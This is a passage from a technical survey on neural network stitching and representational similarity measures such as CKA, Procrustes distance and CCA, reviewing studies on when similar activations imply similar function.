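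In another experiment, Smith and colleagues used the same digit classifier as front and end model. They cut it in two, inserted a stitching layer and trained that layer with every label moved up by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. When the cut came at a later layer, the stitched network was about as accurate on the new labels as the original was on the old ones. The classifier must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart, yet the stitching layer could turn its activations for a 7 into ones that the rest of the network classified as an 8.

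### Why separable clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work largely because the activations form well-separated clusters, one for each class. A short calculation shows why that would be enough. Suppose that the front model gives every input of class $c$ roughly the activation vector $\mu_c$. For each class, choose an activation vector $\nu_c$ that the end model's late layers classify as $c$. The stitching layer $T(a) = Wa + b$ then only has to satisfy

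$$W\mu_c + b = \nu_c \quad \text{for every class } c.$$

With $C$ classes and at least $C - 1$ units in the front model's layer, random vectors $\mu_c$ almost always allow an exact solution, whatever the targets $\nu_c$ are. For example, let red squares have the activations $(1, 0)$ and green squares $(0, 1)$, and let the late layers of a digit classifier need $(5, 2)$ for a "0" and $(1, 6)$ for a "1". Then

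$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 2 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

with no bias turns red into "0" and green into "1". Swapping the columns turns red into "1" and green into "0". The calculation never uses the reason why the inputs fell into those clusters.

Real clusters have some spread. If an activation is $\mu_c + \varepsilon$, the stitching layer outputs $\nu_c + W\varepsilon$, and the answer stays correct as long as $W\varepsilon$ is too small to move the output into another class. Smith and colleagues tested this by widening their noise clusters. At one cut in a digit classifier, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0% as the radius grew from 0.5 to 1. This drop is consistent with the explanation, but it is small, and the calculation is the stronger argument.

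The standard 1×1 convolution applies the same $W$ at every grid position, so it is more restricted than the formula suggests. This restriction may be one reason noise failed at the earliest cuts of the ImageNet classifier, although Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training would have helped.

Researchers could have detected some of these cases by using untrained front models as a control, as Bansal and colleagues did. When Smith and colleagues fed coloured squares through an untrained front model, the composed network again reached 100% at every cut, because colour survives a series of random layers. A researcher who saw this result would know that the test could not distinguish between front models. On a harder task, such as classifying photographs, untrained networks fail at late cuts, so a network that uses texture and one that uses shape would both pass the control.

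The colour experiments also cast doubt on using stitching to decide which of two networks has the better early layers. With the coloured-squares network as the front model, the shape network's accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.9%. With the roles reversed, the coloured-squares network's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 98.5%, so each network's early layers appear better than the other's. Even stitching the shape network to itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, because the stitching layer adapts to the pictures on which it trains. The end model stitched to itself is therefore a fairer baseline than the unstitched one, and against it the first gain shrinks from 2.1 percentage points to 0.4.

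### Late layers in place of early ones

Stitching also pairs layers that should have little in common. Hernandez and colleagues trained 16 small residual networks with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each network into every block of every network. They expected a layer to be interchangeable with its counterpart and perhaps with that layer's neighbours. Instead, a layer could replace any layer at the same relative depth or earlier. For block $i$ of $I$ in the front model and block $j$ of $J$ in the end model, accuracy was high whenever

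$$\frac{j}{J} \leq \frac{i}{I}.$$

Hernandez and colleagues give two main explanations. Later layers may keep more detail about the input than researchers usually assume, or may at least keep its class, which is all the task requires. Alternatively, the stitching layer may "hack" the end model by giving it unusual activations that happen to produce the right answers. To test the second idea, they measured how far the stitched activations were from those the end model normally receives. Stitching layers trained on labels usually produced activations further from the normal ones than layers trained to match those activations did. The difference was smaller than they had expected if the hypothesis were true, and they drew no firm conclusion.

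Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the layer's usual activations from those that unrelated pictures produce. They then applied the detector to the output of stitching layers trained by hard label matching. A score of 0.5 means the detector cannot distinguish stitched activations from normal ones, and a score of 1 means it separates them completely. When they fed the output of the last of eight blocks in a ResNet-18 back in after the first block, the composed network was as accurate as the original, but the detector score was 1. The later layers were therefore classifying accurately from activations unlike any that ordinary pictures produce there.

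By contrast, whenever direct matching indicated high similarity, the stitched activations looked normal. Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether each method could identify corresponding layers. Each layer should be most similar to itself within one network, and to the layer at the same depth in a network that differs in seed. The table shows how often each method found these matches for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

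| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Different seeds, ResNet-18 | Different seeds, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

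The most serious failures of hard label matching occur within a single network. When a layer is stitched to itself, the direct-matching solution changes nothing. Training started from that solution and then moved away from it to gain accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend direct matching, though they consider label matching suitable for showing that two networks are *not* similar. Their evidence for direct matching is weaker for separately trained transformers, where its accuracy is barely above chance.

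### Inputs that the front model cannot tell apart

Direct matching keeps the activations realistic, but it can still miss a difference in the features that two networks use. Suppose the front model computes $f(x) = x_1$, the end model computes $g(x) = x_2$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the available data, either both 1 or both −1. A stitching layer that changes nothing then matches the end model's activations and output perfectly.

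Athanasiadis and colleagues trace the problem to invariances, changes to an input that leave a network's activations unchanged. In the example, $f$ is invariant to $x_2$ and $g$ to $x_1$. They call two networks forward compatible if a stitching layer can map the front model's activations so that the end model's late layers still perform their task, which is what ordinary stitching tests. The networks are backward compatible if inputs that have identical representations in the front model also have matching representations in the end model. Athanasiadis and colleagues require both properties, and networks can have one without the other.

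Their method, invariance-aware stitching, has four steps:

1. For each training picture $x$, start with a picture $x'$ of random noise.
2. Adjust the pixels of $x'$ over 200 steps, by the image inversion described earlier, until the front model's activations at the cut are nearly the same as for $x$.
3. Train the stitching layer on these synthetic pictures alone, so that the composed network $h$ reproduces the end model's response to $x'$.
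4. Test the composed network on ordinary pictures and compare its predictions with the end model's.

The pictures $x$ and $x'$ are called identically represented inputs, since the front model barely distinguishes them at the cut. The composed network receives nothing but the front model's activations, so it must treat them almost alike too. If training succeeds, then

$$h(x) \approx h(x') \approx g(x').$$

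This is close to $g(x)$, the prediction the test requires, only if the end model responds to $x'$ as it does to $x$. In the example, $x'$ has the same $x_1$ as $x$ but a random $x_2$. The end model's output for $x'$ is then unrelated to $x_1$, so the best stitching layer under squared error always outputs the average, 0. On the ordinary data, where the end model outputs 1 or −1, the composed network now fails.

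The repair can't work with hard label matching, because the target for $x'$ is the label of $x$ and training never uses the end model's own response to $x'$. Athanasiadis and colleagues use hard label matching as a control. If label matching on the synthetic pictures still gives good results on ordinary ones, the synthetic pictures have kept the information about the class.

For the other objectives, they add one of their own between direct and soft label matching, called functional latent alignment. Let $h_l(x)$ be the activations at layer $l$ of the end model inside the composed network, where the cut is after layer $j$ and the end model has $k$ layers. The stitching layer minimises

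$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} C_l\,\frac{\|h_l(x) - g_{\leq l}(x)\|}{\|g_{\leq l}(x)\|}\right],$$

with weights $C_l$ that add up to 1 and are equal by default. The first term, $l = j$, is direct matching at the cut. The others compare what the later layers make of the stitched activations, up to the layer before the output. A mismatch that later layers ignore therefore counts for less than under direct matching, but reaching the right output by unusual activations along the way still costs something. The division stops layers with large activations from dominating.

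Athanasiadis and colleagues score the result with a normalised form of agreement probability,

$$\frac{\sum_c g_c(x)\,h_c(x)}{\max\big\{\sum_c g_c(x)^2,\; \sum_c h_c(x)^2\big\}},$$

averaged over the test pictures. Two identical predictions of [0.5, 0.5] now score 1 instead of 0.5, and [0.99, 0.01] against [0.51, 0.49] scores 0.52.

### Tests with planted pixels

To check the repair, Athanasiadis and colleagues needed networks whose features they controlled. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures with added pixels whose colour gave away the class. On ordinary CIFAR-10 this network did only slightly better than chance, so it relied almost entirely on the pixels. They stitched it into a normally trained end model, which performed comparably on pictures with and without the pixels. For comparison, they used three other front models: the end model itself, a network trained from a different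 seed, and one trained by self-supervision with SimCLR.

With ordinary stitching, every objective gave high agreement at late cuts, even for the network that relied on the pixels, so the failure that Smith and colleagues found is not specific to label matching. With invariance-aware stitching, agreement for the pixel network soon fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. Agreement also fell more steeply from one front model to the next, in the expected order, starting with the end model itself.

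A second test checked whether the stitching layer would use cues that neither network had met in training. The front model had learned ten ImageNet classes and the end model CIFAR-10, both without planted pixels. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained the stitching layer on CIFAR-10 pictures with such pixels and then measured

$$\text{excess agreement} = \text{agreement with matching pixels} - \text{agreement with pixels moved to other classes}.$$

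A positive value shows that the composed network depends on the pixels, and only the stitching layer could have learned to use them. Ordinary stitching used the pixels under every objective, and most when each class's pixel had a fixed position. The value was much smaller under invariance-aware stitching, and often close to zero.

Other architectures and a 100-class version of ImageNet gave similar results, with some exceptions. Soft label matching still used the planted pixels to some extent. In a larger vision transformer, it also failed to match the network to itself, even though a stitching layer that changes nothing would have worked. No objective was best in every setting, and those that reached the highest agreement tended to exploit unseen cues more.

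### The dispute over adversarially trained networks

Earlier research suggested that robust (adversarially trained) networks rely on different features from ordinary ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, tested whether stitching would reveal the difference. They combined two robust ResNet-18 networks with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and trained the stitching layers on labels. Every combination worked at every cut, with accuracy between that of the two original networks or higher than both.

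The results differed for robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack. With an ordinary front model, the composed network lost its robustness once the cut was past the first few layers. With a robust front model and an ordinary end model, it stayed robust only if the cut was in the last layers. The stitching layer itself caused part of the loss, since even a robust network stitched to itself became more accurate but less robust.

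Balogh and Jelasity therefore trained the stitching layers on adversarial examples as well. Two robust networks stitched this way kept their accuracy and robustness. A robust network stitched to an ordinary one generally did not, except when the robust network supplied the early layers and the cut was near the output or, to a lesser extent, when it supplied the later layers and the cut was near the input. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that late layers are easy to match because both kinds of network have already clustered their activations by class. Smith and colleagues explain their own results the same way.

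The 2023 study found that robust and ordinary networks are compatible for accuracy but mostly not for robustness. According to the study, a claim of functional similarity is meaningless unless it names the property that the stitch should preserve.

Athanasiadis and colleagues re-examined whether robust and ordinary networks are compatible, using two of each. They trained and tested the stitching layers separately on clean and adversarial pictures. Stitching by direct matching or functional latent alignment made all combinations look compatible on both kinds of picture. Invariance-aware stitching revealed differences between robust and ordinary networks even on clean pictures, where the earlier study had found them compatible. Pairs of robust networks agreed most.

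The two findings are compatible because an ordinary network's late layers can classify pictures correctly from a robust network's activations even if the two networks ignore different changes to the input. Two ordinary networks that differed only in seed agreed less than two robust networks did, so part of the low agreement between a robust and an ordinary network may come from invariances peculiar to each ordinary network rather than from adversarial training.

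Klabunde and colleagues objected that earlier evidence that robust networks are similar came mainly from representational similarity, not from comparing predictions. Invariance-aware stitching compares predictions on ordinary pictures, but the stitching layer learns only from synthetic ones. Two networks that use the same features of real photographs could therefore score badly because they respond differently to the noise-like pictures used to train the layer.

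Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "oracle", or known correct answer, for functional similarity, so they cannot say which form of stitching reflects it most faithfully. Their pixel tests come closest to providing one, because the pixel network and the ordinary one clearly depend on different cues. Nobody has such an answer for robust and ordinary networks.

### Exchanging information in both directions

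*Model Alignment Search* takes another approach, based on causal intervention. It replaces only part of the end model's activations, whereas an ordinary stitch replaces all of them, and it requires the exchange to work in both directions.

Each network gets its own trained matrix $Q$, a rotation with an overall scale factor. It rearranges the activations so that a chosen number of coordinates carry the information that affects the network's behaviour and the rest carry everything else. Let $a_f$ and $a_g$ be the activations of the two networks for two different inputs, and let $D$ be a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. For layers of equal width, the intervention on $g$ is

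$$a_g^{\text{new}} = Q_g^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q_g a_g + D\,Q_f a_f\big].$$

The method rotates both networks' activations, copies the chosen coordinates from $f$ into $g$, rotates back and runs the rest of $g$. Suppose both networks read a series of symbols and must then produce one response per symbol. If $f$ has read five symbols and $g$ three, $g$ should produce five responses after the copy. Training adjusts the rotation matrices so that such exchanges succeed from $f$ to $g$, from $g$ to $f$ and within each network. The score is the accuracy on new exchanges in the direction where it is lowest.

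In small recurrent networks trained on this counting task, ordinary stitching was nearly perfect even when the stitching matrix passed on only two dimensions, while the exchange method needed about four. A stitch needs fewer dimensions because it only has to supply one workable activation vector for each behaviour, and it can use parts of the front model's activations that have no effect on that model's own output. In the exchange method, the copied coordinates must work alongside the rest of the receiving network's activations.

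The method also detected a known difference in how networks count. A recurrent network keeps a running count in its hidden state, while the transformers trained on this task recompute the count at each step. The exchange score between their hidden states was low, although CKA indicated substantial similarity.

Most of these experiments used small networks and simple number tasks, and the chosen coordinates may still include some irrelevant activity. The method may also fail to distinguish the colour network from the shape network. If colour and digit always match in the data and the copied coordinates hold only the class, the exchange could succeed in both directions even though one network identifies the class by colour and the other by shape.

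## Whether similar internal activations mean similar functions

Stitching requires training a new layer for every comparison, and that layer can make unrelated networks look compatible. Many researchers instead apply a fixed formula to the activations of two layers. The formula measures representational similarity, but people often take a high value as evidence that two networks compute the same thing. Whether a high value is evidence of this depends on which differences the formula and the later layers each ignore.

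### Three measures of activation similarity

The matrix $A$ holds one layer's activations for $n$ inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit, and $B$ holds another layer's activations for the same inputs. Each column in both matrices has its mean subtracted.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced, is

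$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\|A^\top B\|_F^2}{\|A^\top A\|_F\,\|B^\top B\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. One can also compute it by making a table for each layer of the inner products between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It stays the same if someone rotates or reflects the activations, reorders the units or multiplies the whole layer by one factor.

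The orthogonal Procrustes distance ignores the same changes. After dividing each matrix by its norm $\|\cdot\|_F$, one rotates $A$ until it lies as close as possible to $B$:

$$d_{\text{Proc}}(A,B) = \min_{R^\top R = I}\|AR - B\|_F^2 = 2 - 2\,\|A^\top B\|_*.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The distance is 0 if a rotation makes the layers identical and can't exceed 2.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of units in $A$ and the weighted sum of units in $B$ that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either network's activations leaves the CCA score unchanged. This includes rescaling single units, which changes the CKA and Procrustes scores.

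The next layer of a ReLU network can undo an invertible linear transformation of the activations, such as a rescaling, so it seems reasonable for a similarity measure to ignore these transformations. But Kornblith and colleagues show that no measure that ignores all of them is meaningful when a layer has more dimensions than there are inputs. The activation vectors are then usually linearly independent, so an invertible linear map can turn them into any other such set, and all such pairs of layers get the same score.

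A layer with two units shows how differently the measures can behave. After centring, one unit records a picture's brightness as 10 or −10 and the other records its class as 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The table compares the full layer with copies that lack one unit:

| | Without the class unit | Without the brightness unit |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.99995 | 0.01 |
| Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | 0.01 | 1.80 |
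| Average canonical correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best possible accuracy on the class | 50% | 100% |

CKA reports almost perfect similarity when the class information is gone and almost none when all of it remains. Procrustes has the same problem to a lesser degree, while CCA gives the two units equal weight. None of the three measures accounts for how later layers use the activations.

### Comparing the scores with behaviour

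Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, checked whether such failures occur in trained networks. They used BERT, an early transformer language model, and deleted the principal components of a layer's activations (uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them), starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from the remaining activations whether a film review was positive.

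For each measure, they counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between networks with different seeds. In BERT's last layer, where the probe began at 80% accuracy, the measures reached that point after very different losses:

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

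Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that contribute more to the layer's activations. It detected the deletions early but had the opposite fault of being too sensitive to the random seed. By this measure, the seventh layers of two BERT networks with different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network.

Ding and colleagues then turned the comparison into a benchmark. They picked the representation with the best score on some behaviour from a collection. They computed how far every other representation was from it in activations and in that behaviour, and correlated the two rankings. The table gives some of the Spearman correlations, including those for a 14-layer residual network.

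| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: seed of the final training stage | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: seeds of both training stages | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
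| BERT: seeds of both training stages | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14: seed and layer | Probe for CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet-14: seed | Accuracy on distorted CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The correlations are highest when the representations come from different layers of BERT, which differ a great deal. When only the seeds vary, the correlations range from moderate to near zero. The moderate correlations are still notable because Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary sentences but measured accuracy on unusual ones. The networks' accuracies on the unusual sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, so there was more variation to predict.

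The benchmark compares accuracies, not individual predictions, so a measure gets no credit for detecting that two equally accurate networks err on different inputs.

Klabunde and colleagues found only a few studies that relate activation measures to behaviour. In these studies, Procrustes often did better than CKA or CCA, and in one of them a newer measure, GULP, did better than both CKA and CCA. *ReSi* (2024) broadened the comparison to 24 measures and six tests on networks for images, text and graphs. It is meant to help researchers choose a measure for a given kind of data or architecture, but it doesn't examine how preprocessing or a measure's settings affect the results.

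### Changing CKA but not the output

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived how far CKA can fall when part of a representation moves. Take a centred set of activation vectors. Leave a subset $S$, which makes up a share $\rho$ of them, in place and move all the others by a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and altered sets approaches

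$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components, and $D$ estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy.

The move doesn't change the output if the next layer gives the chosen direction a weight of zero. A linear classifier also gives the same answers if one class moves further from the boundary. In the two-unit layer, for example, we can move every picture of class 1 far away along the class unit. The boundary at zero still separates the classes, but the three factors are 1, $1/101$ and about 1.01, so CKA falls from 1 to about 0.01.

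Moving a single vector far from the rest can bring CKA close to zero. After centring, this is equivalent to moving all the other vectors the opposite way. With 10,000 inputs, a vector of typical length and $D = 100$, CKA approaches about 0.001 as the vector moves farther away. Outliers can also inflate CKA. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high similarity between the late layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs. They also trained networks to produce chosen CKA values, high or low, with little change in behaviour.

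Other examples need no outliers. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of representations that are related exactly by an invertible linear map but have a CKA of $2M/(M^2+1)$, where $M$ can be arbitrarily large. At $M = 100$ the CKA is 0.02, yet an affine stitching layer could convert either representation into the other without error. Noise that later layers ignore can also lower CKA. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), strong noise in many dimensions can reduce CKA to the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$ for a $k$-dimensional representation and $P$ inputs, which is 0.1 for ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs.

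CKA can also be high for layers that have nothing in common. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that CKA tends towards 1, even for random matrices, as the number of units grows relative to the number of inputs. For two layers of $p$ units with independent, normally distributed activations on $n$ inputs, its value is roughly $p/(n+p)$. With 4,000 units and 1,000 inputs, chance level is about 0.8. A debiased version removes this effect by leaving out the inner product of each input with itself.

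These examples show that neither a high nor a low CKA value is enough to determine whether two layers can serve the same function. Choosing the inputs more carefully doesn't fully solve this problem. When Athanasiadis and colleagues computed CKA on the synthetic images from their invariance-aware method, the CKA value could still differ considerably from the stitching result.

### Information about the task

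*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines functional similarity by the information that activations carry about the correct answer, not by the networks' own answers. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the activations of two layers for a random input, and let $Y$ be the correct answer. The conditional mutual information $I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1)$ is how much learning $Z_2$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ when $Z_1$ is already known. The two layers are functionally similar for the task if $I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1)$ and $I(Z_1; Y \mid Z_2)$ are both zero, meaning that neither layer adds information about $Y$ to the other.

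Almudévar and Ortega state that two layers meet this condition exactly when each can be stitched into the other without increasing the loss. They assume that the stitching layer can be arbitrarily complex and that the late layers are optimal, meaning that they give the true probability of each answer based on the activations they normally receive. Under these assumptions, similar layers can be stitched both ways, but being able to stitch two layers both ways does not guarantee that they are similar.

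Suppose that $Y$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that each of two layers holds a copy of $Y$ that is wrong 10% of the time, with independent errors. An identity stitch works perfectly in both directions, because either copy supports 90% accuracy. But knowing one copy leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about $Y$, while knowing both leaves 0.26 bits, so each layer adds 0.21 bits of information to the other. The published proof shows only that the two layers hold *equal amounts* of information about $Y$, not that they hold the same information.

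If each layer determines $Y$ completely, neither can add information about $Y$ to the other, so the two layers meet the definition. A layer that records only colour and a layer that records only shape are therefore functionally similar in this sense on the coloured digits of the previous section. They stop being similar when colour and digit no longer match, so the definition depends on the inputs, as disagreement does.

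### From fine tasks to coarse ones

Similarity on a detailed task carries over to any simpler task whose answer follows from the detailed one. If $Y' = g(Y)$, learning about $Y'$ can't reveal more than learning about $Y$, so

$$I(Z_2; Y' \mid Z_1) \leq I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = 0.$$

Two layers can hold the same information for one task but different information for a more detailed one. Suppose that pictures show cats, dogs, cars and trucks equally often. One layer separates cats, dogs and vehicles, while another separates cars, trucks and animals. Both hold the same information about whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle. For the four-way task, each layer adds an average of half a bit per picture to the other, because it settles a one-bit question for half of the pictures.

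The most detailed task is to reconstruct the input $X$. Almudévar and Ortega call two layers representationally similar if they hold the same information about $X$. Representational similarity in this sense implies functional similarity on every task whose answer is a function of $X$.

This kind of representational similarity has nothing to do with geometry. An encrypted picture holds the same information as the original for anyone who can decrypt it, but a linear classifier could do very little with it. Almudévar and Ortega therefore also use *usable* information, which depends on a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors:

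$$\text{usable information} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve with no input, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$ is the lowest that any can achieve from $Z$. For XOR with four equally likely inputs, the same inputs provide 0 bits of usable information to linear classifiers and 1 bit to networks with two hidden ReLU units.

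In these terms, the increase in loss after stitching is the usable information that the end model's activations add to the front model's, when the only predictors allowed are the end model's late layers with or without a stitching layer in front. Each of these predictors reads only one of the two layers, so this method cannot measure the 0.21 bits in the example of the two noisy copies.

Enlarging $\mathcal{V}$, the set of allowed maps, can raise the measured similarity of two representations but can't lower it. Almudévar and Ortega map one layer's activations to another's and measure how much of the second layer's variance the map can reproduce. They do this in both directions and keep the lower score. For every pair of layers, the score was lowest when they allowed only rotations, higher when they also allowed scaling, and highest when they allowed any affine map.

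Their experiments covered 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. In fully connected networks, the score for rotation with scaling explained 94% of the variation in CKA. As this score approached 1, so did the probability that a stitched network kept at least 95% of the end model's accuracy, but stitching often worked at low scores too. On CIFAR-100, similarity for the 20 broad categories was almost always at least as high as for the 100 individual classes.

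These results are more favorable to CKA than the constructed counterexamples are. Ordinary training seems to produce few layers in which a direction with very little variance determines the network's output, at least among these networks. The study included no transformers and compared layers only within the same broad type of architecture.

### A limit on the stitching error

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove that sufficiently similar activations guarantee a working stitch. Let $E$ be the end model's mean squared error and let $\tilde A$ be the mean squared error of the best linear prediction of its activations from the front model's. Suppose also that the late layers never enlarge a difference between activations by more than a factor $\kappa$. The best linear stitching layer then gives an error of at most

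$$E + \kappa^2\tilde A + 2\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A\,E} = \big(\sqrt{E} + \kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}\big)^2.$$

The proof uses the stitching layer from direct matching. The layer's output differs from the end model's activations by a root mean square of $\sqrt{\tilde A}$. The late layers turn this into a difference of at most $\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}$ in the final output, which adds to the existing error of $\sqrt{E}$. With $E = 0.04$ and $\tilde A = 0.01$, the limit is 0.09 if $\kappa = 1$ but 1.44 if $\kappa = 10$. Each layer of a deep network may enlarge differences, so $\kappa$ can be so large that the limit is too loose to be useful.

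Insulla and colleagues present this as a link between stitching and kernel alignment, which is CKA without the centring, but $\tilde A$ is a regression error that CKA doesn't determine. For the pairs in *Contravariance Theory*, CKA can be close to 0 while $\tilde A$ is exactly 0. In the two-unit layer, losing the class unit leaves only 1% of the variance unexplained, but that 1% contains all the information required for classification.

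The guarantee goes only from alignment to stitching similarity. Insulla and colleagues note that representations can be similar in the stitching sense without being aligned. The guarantee also doesn't cover the front model's own late layers.

### Linear networks, where the whole set of solutions is known

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how function and representation can come apart in a network with two layers and no nonlinearity, $\hat y = W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, the replacement

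$$W_1 \to QW_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2Q^{-1}$$

leaves the output alone but changes the hidden activations from $h$ to $Qh$. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ gives a different function with the same hidden activations.

Hidden activations can vary so much without affecting a network's answers that Braun and colleagues could arrange them in the shape of an elephant. They also changed a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on MNIST, so that its activations for 1,024 training pictures formed an image of two elephants. Its predicted classes stayed the same on the whole training set.

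This freedom disappears if the weights solve the task with the smallest possible $\|W_1\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$. The hidden activations are then fixed up to a rotation, and rotation doesn't change the inner products that CKA compares, so those are fully fixed. The same is true of solutions that minimise $\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$, where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. The two kinds of solution generally have different inner products, so two networks with the same function can still differ somewhat under CKA.

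Braun and colleagues then looked for a reason networks might end up with such constrained representations. Robustness to noise in the weights can favour one factorisation of the product $W_2W_1$ over another, while accuracy on new data and robustness to noisy inputs depend only on the product itself.

The one-dimensional task $y = 6x$ shows why. Any weights with $w_1w_2 = 6$ solve it. If independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs both weights, the expected squared error at $x = 1$ is

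$$\sigma^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \sigma^4.$$

The first term is $37\sigma^2$ for the weights 1 and 6, but $12\sigma^2$ if both weights are $\sqrt6$. In general, the solutions that minimise $\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$ are the least sensitive to noise in the weights. In Braun and colleagues' ReLU experiments, trained networks also withstood noise in the weights better than altered copies with rescaled, duplicated or useless units.

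A measure of activation similarity is more informative about function when training has kept the weights or activations small, for example with a penalty on large weights. When Braun and colleagues compared representations by linear regression, the fit depended more on the kind of solution each network had learned than on whether the two networks computed the same function. The fit could be good even when the networks computed different functions.

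### When nearly equal outputs leave the activations free

If two classifiers give exactly the same soft predictions on every input, an affine map must relate their last hidden layers, provided that each has more classes than units in that layer and sufficiently varied output weights. Soft predictions determine the differences between class scores, which are an affine function of the last hidden activations, so under these conditions one can recover the activations from the predictions. Language models usually meet the size condition, because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens and have only thousands of units in the last layer, but ten-class image classifiers usually do not.

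Nearly equal predictions do not guarantee that one network's activations can be recovered from the other's. Suppose that the last hidden units of two networks are their class scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. For every picture of a cat, both networks give "cat" a score of 20 and every other class except "dog" a score of 0. The "dog" score varies between 0 and 10, depending on the shape of the ears in one network and on the colour of the background in the other. The two networks' probabilities for any class then differ by less than 0.00005, but if ear shape and background colour are unrelated, no function can recover one network's dog score from the other's.

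The variation is easy to miss in the outputs, because softmax makes both scores negligible next to a score of 20, but it is clear in the activations. It would matter if someone reused the last hidden layer for another task, such as sorting cats by ear shape.

### The claim that capable models converge

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024 that the representations of different AI models become more alike as the models grow larger and more capable. They conjectured that these representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to Insulla and colleagues, the evidence came from measures similar to kernel alignment, and alignment also correlated with performance.

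Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found that CKA between image classifiers with different seeds approached 1 as layers became wider, and that early layers approached it at smaller widths. But chance-level CKA also rises with width when units outnumber inputs. Showing that wide networks have learned more similar features would therefore require debiased CKA or a comparison with untrained networks of the same width.

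How similar two models appear can also depend on the dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examined whether pairs of models that look similar on one dataset also look similar on others. The training objective was a main influence on how consistent the similarities were, while architecture and model size mattered less. Growing similarity on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that models are converging in general, especially if their objectives differ.

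If capable models did converge, their parts should become easier to exchange. A linear map could convert activations from a layer in one model to those of a layer in another with little error, and a linear classifier could read most of the same information from either layer. Convergence would explain why stitching works between models trained with different methods.

Models with similar activations can still give different answers, because their last layers may use the shared features differently, as in the two small networks with identical hidden units and the outputs $2A - 3B + 1$ and $-2A + 3B + 1$. They may also make different mistakes. Accurate models err on few inputs, so differences between their activations on those inputs may add almost nothing to an average over the whole dataset. Ding and colleagues compared residual networks that differed only in seed and found that distances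 between activations barely predicted differences in accuracy on distorted pictures.

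## How alike separately trained networks turn out to be

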